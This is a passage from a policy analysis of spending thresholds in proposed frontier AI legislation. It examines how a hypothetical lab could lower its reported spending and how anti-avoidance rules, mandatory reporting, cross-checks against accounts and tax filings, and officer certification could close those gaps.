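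Legislators can set the main definition in a statute and let an agency write and update a more detailed one, as *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes. Agency rules are easier to change than statutes but easier to challenge in court, and they cannot override the statute. The July text lets the Under Secretary define a substantial modification of a model this way, but it has no similar provision for spending.

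### Anti-avoidance rules

An anti-avoidance rule can cover schemes that its drafters did not foresee. Article 13 of the Digital Markets Act forbids platform companies from dividing their services by contractual, commercial or technical means to get under the thresholds. If the European Commission suspects that a company has done so, it can demand the relevant information and designate the company as a gatekeeper anyway. In a 2023 dispute over what counts as one service, Apple argued that Safari was three separate browsers, for phones, tablets and computers, and that only the phone version was large enough to qualify. The Commission treated them as one browser.

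American merger law has a broader rule against avoidance. Companies must notify the government of deals above a certain size ($126.4 million in 2025) and wait for a review. If they use a transaction or other device to avoid that duty, officials disregard it and apply the law to the substance of the deal.

Penalties can be too small to deter anyone. In 2016 Canon bought Toshiba's medical equipment business for about $6 billion. It paid before the competition reviews were complete, while a newly created company held the voting shares, which it had bought for a nominal sum. The US government called this a scheme to avoid the waiting period for merger review, and in 2019 Canon and Toshiba settled for $2.5 million each. A one-time penalty of that size would not deter a company that saves $15 million a year by avoiding an AI law.

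Tax law uses a more exact test, called economic substance, which Congress wrote into the tax code in 2010. A transaction counts only if it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position apart from tax and the taxpayer has a substantial purpose for it apart from tax. The penalty for failing the test is 20 percent of the unpaid tax, or 40 percent if the taxpayer did not disclose the transaction, so a company with a doubtful scheme has a reason to disclose it.

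A similar test would sort Lab X's moves fairly well:

- The sister company would fail. The same shareholders own both companies in the same proportions, and Lab X gets the same work as before.
- Replacing a sale of shares and a cash rental with cloud credits would probably fail if Lab X did it to lower its total. If Lab X took the credits because it had no cash, they would count as a real transaction, and their value would still be in dispute.
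- The partner's research would survive, because the partner would lose its own money if the work failed.
- Renaming engineers would be unaffected, because no transaction takes place. An anti-avoidance rule cannot replace a clear definition of development.

The main drawback of a purpose test is uncertainty for honest companies. A laboratory that takes credits for ordinary commercial reasons would have to keep evidence of those reasons in case an official asked. The test also depends on emails and drafts that a regulator sees only after opening a case, and the July text gives the regulator no power to demand documents.

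The July text contains no anti-avoidance rule for its thresholds, but its provision on emergency orders comes close to one. An order suspending a dangerous model binds the developer's affiliates, its successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts in concert with the developer. Unless the order provides otherwise, it also covers modified versions of the model. Similar language in the tier definitions would cover a cooperating sister company without the need to trace who controls it.

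### Seven principles for counting

Casper and colleagues offer the most detailed proposal for a standard way of counting. They wrote its seven principles for the cost and compute of a single project, without any particular law in mind. The July text, which totals a company's spending, follows some of the principles but not others.

| Principle | July text |
|---|---|
| Count everything a developer spends on a project, including failed and discarded work | Largely meets it |
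| Leave out free, openly available resources made by others | Meets it, since a free download costs nothing |
| Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society | Does the opposite, by counting security and evaluation |
| Allow reasonable estimates where exact figures are not available | Silent |
| Require an itemised report that an outsider can audit | Requires no report of spending |
| Use separate thresholds for cost and compute, each enough on its own | Requires a company to exceed both, and a revenue threshold too |
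| Update thresholds and counting standards regularly | Requires a review every two years, and allows only increases |

Casper and colleagues explain the first principle through arguments a developer might make for excluding a cost. The developer could claim that some calculations, such as multiplications by zero, were unnecessary in theory. It could also claim that preparing data or training a "teacher" model was too far removed from the final run to count, or that a rejected version contributed nothing to the released one. Casper and colleagues also accept that some basic research will not clearly belong to one project. A company-wide total avoids this last problem because Lab X doesn't need to assign its research to any one model.

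A company-wide total also covers a case that the second principle misses. If a developer publishes a half-finished model and then uses it as a free resource, the money it spent on that model still counts toward the 36-month total.

Separate thresholds are useful because a developer can trade spending against compute. Text that people write is expensive and takes no compute, while text that a model generates is cheap and takes a lot. A developer near the dollar line can use more generated text, and one near the compute line can buy more human writing. Under the July text, staying below either line is enough to avoid regulation. Separate thresholds make this harder because the switch that lowers one total raises the other.

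Of the seven principles, the exemption for safety work is the most open to abuse. The itemised report is the most useful, because it costs little and without it nobody can tell whether a company followed the other six.

### Checking the figure

The regulator needs a filing before it can check a company's spending, but the July text doesn't require any company to report it. *Congress moves at tech pace* suggests extending the Act's register of developers to the lowest tier. If every frontier developer had to register and report its total spending, the regulator would have a short list of companies and a spending figure for each.

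The register would also help officials trace ownership. The July text requires a privately held large developer to list everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it. Lab X's three founders each own 18 percent of both Lab X and its sister company, so an official with such a list for both companies would see the connection at once.

An examiner would next compare the reported figure with the audited accounts, starting from total spending instead of the items the company chose to include. Suppose Lab X's accounts show $1,400 million of operating costs and equipment purchases over the 36 months, and it reports $850 million of AI development spending. The examiner would ask it to explain the other $550 million.

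| Part of the gap | Amount |
|---|---|
| Customer service and administration that really are unrelated to development | $200 million |
| Staff and shared computing that Lab X renamed | $200 million |
| Computing bought with shares, at the shares' value | $150 million |

The comparison would expose the two methods that leave traces in Lab X's own books. It would miss spending by the sister company and the partner, which is recorded in their own accounts, so the filing would also need to list everyone who did AI work for Lab X for less than full price.

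Tax returns are a second point of comparison. They are confidential, but a law could require each developer to attach a copy of its research-credit claim. The claim should normally be lower than the AI development total because the credit excludes foreign research and a company's own chips. If Lab X claimed the credit on $400 million of wages but reported only $300 million of staff costs to the AI regulator, it would have to explain the difference.

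Cloud providers' records are a third source of evidence. An invoice shows how many chip-hours a customer used and whether it paid in cash or credits, but not what the computing was for. Only the laboratory's own systems show whether a chip was training a model or answering customers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measure of how the company divides its computing. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators from several organisations monitor such figures through access to its internal systems, which would create an independent record of the kind of split that Lab X changed by counting clock hours. Anthropic's offer is voluntary, and a company trying to stay under a threshold would be the least likely to make a similar one.

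A senior officer should sign the figure. Under American law, knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency already carries up to five years in prison. Executives who knowingly certify a listed company's false financial reports face up to ten. These penalties fall on individuals, who cannot treat them as a business expense, whereas the July text fines a large developer $10,000 a day for false information in its registration. The threat of prison would stop Lab X from claiming that fifty engineers did no development work, but not from choosing the more convenient of two honest methods.

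Closer checks above a threshold give companies a reason to stay below it, even when the rules don't change. *Under the Radar* (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, 2018) studies a unit of the Spanish tax authority that applies the same tax law as elsewhere but closely monitors companies reporting more than €6 million in annual revenue. Companies bunched just below €6 million to avoid the unit. The bunching was stronger in industries where sales leave a longer paper trail, such as those that sell mainly to other businesses. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez conclude that monitoring and paper records strengthen each other. Extra officials can do a lot with invoices but little about unrecorded cash sales, so companies with invoices have more reason to avoid the unit. They also calculate that extending the closer monitoring to smaller companies would bring substantial gains.

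The Spanish result suggests that companies could avoid checks that apply only above a spending threshold. If a law required spending reports only from companies that spent more than $800 million, some would claim to have spent $790 million and report nothing. Requiring reports from every frontier developer avoids this, because compute, rather than spending, determines which companies are covered. The study also suggests that more inspectors would do little about relabelled staff time unless companies had to keep records of that time.

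HMRC's estimate of error and fraud in Britain's research tax relief more than tripled once it examined randomly selected claims, which supports checking at random as well as on suspicion. There are so few frontier developers that an AI regulator could examine all of them every year.

### The case for a simpler rule

Each repair adds words that somebody must interpret, so a legislator might reasonably prefer a short rule with loopholes. The companies that matter most cannot escape any version, and those that can are growing and will not escape for long. Using every move that could work under the July text, a company with Lab X's mix of costs could leave the tier with a true total of up to about $1.78 billion. If its spending doubled every year, it would go from $1 billion to that figure in about ten months. In that case, a detailed definition would cover each such company less than a year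 earlier than a short one would.

Detailed definitions also cost honest companies money. A laboratory that spends $600 million and isn't trying to avoid regulation would still have to price its credits, trace its owners and keep time records to show that it was below the threshold. Large companies already employ people to do this.

Legislators could instead lower the threshold and accept that companies will reclassify some spending. Lab X reports $850 million of the $1,600 million it spends, or about 53 percent. A threshold of $530 million would cover any company that truly spent $1 billion, even if it used all of Lab X's methods. It would also cover honest companies that spend between $530 million and $1 billion. If there were three of them, and compliance cost each the $15 million a year guessed for Lab X, the simpler rule would cost them $45 million a year in total.

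The weakness of this argument is that it penalises honest companies for the behaviour of aggressive ones. Two laboratories that each spent $900 million would face different duties depending on how aggressively their lawyers had classified the spending, and the one the law didn't cover would probably need an auditor more. Simple rules don't settle every question either. California chose a plain revenue test, yet *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) still lists which companies the law should cover among the design choices facing the state a year after it passed.

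If a rule has loopholes, someone also needs the power to lower its threshold as companies find new loopholes. Under the July text, only Congress could do that.
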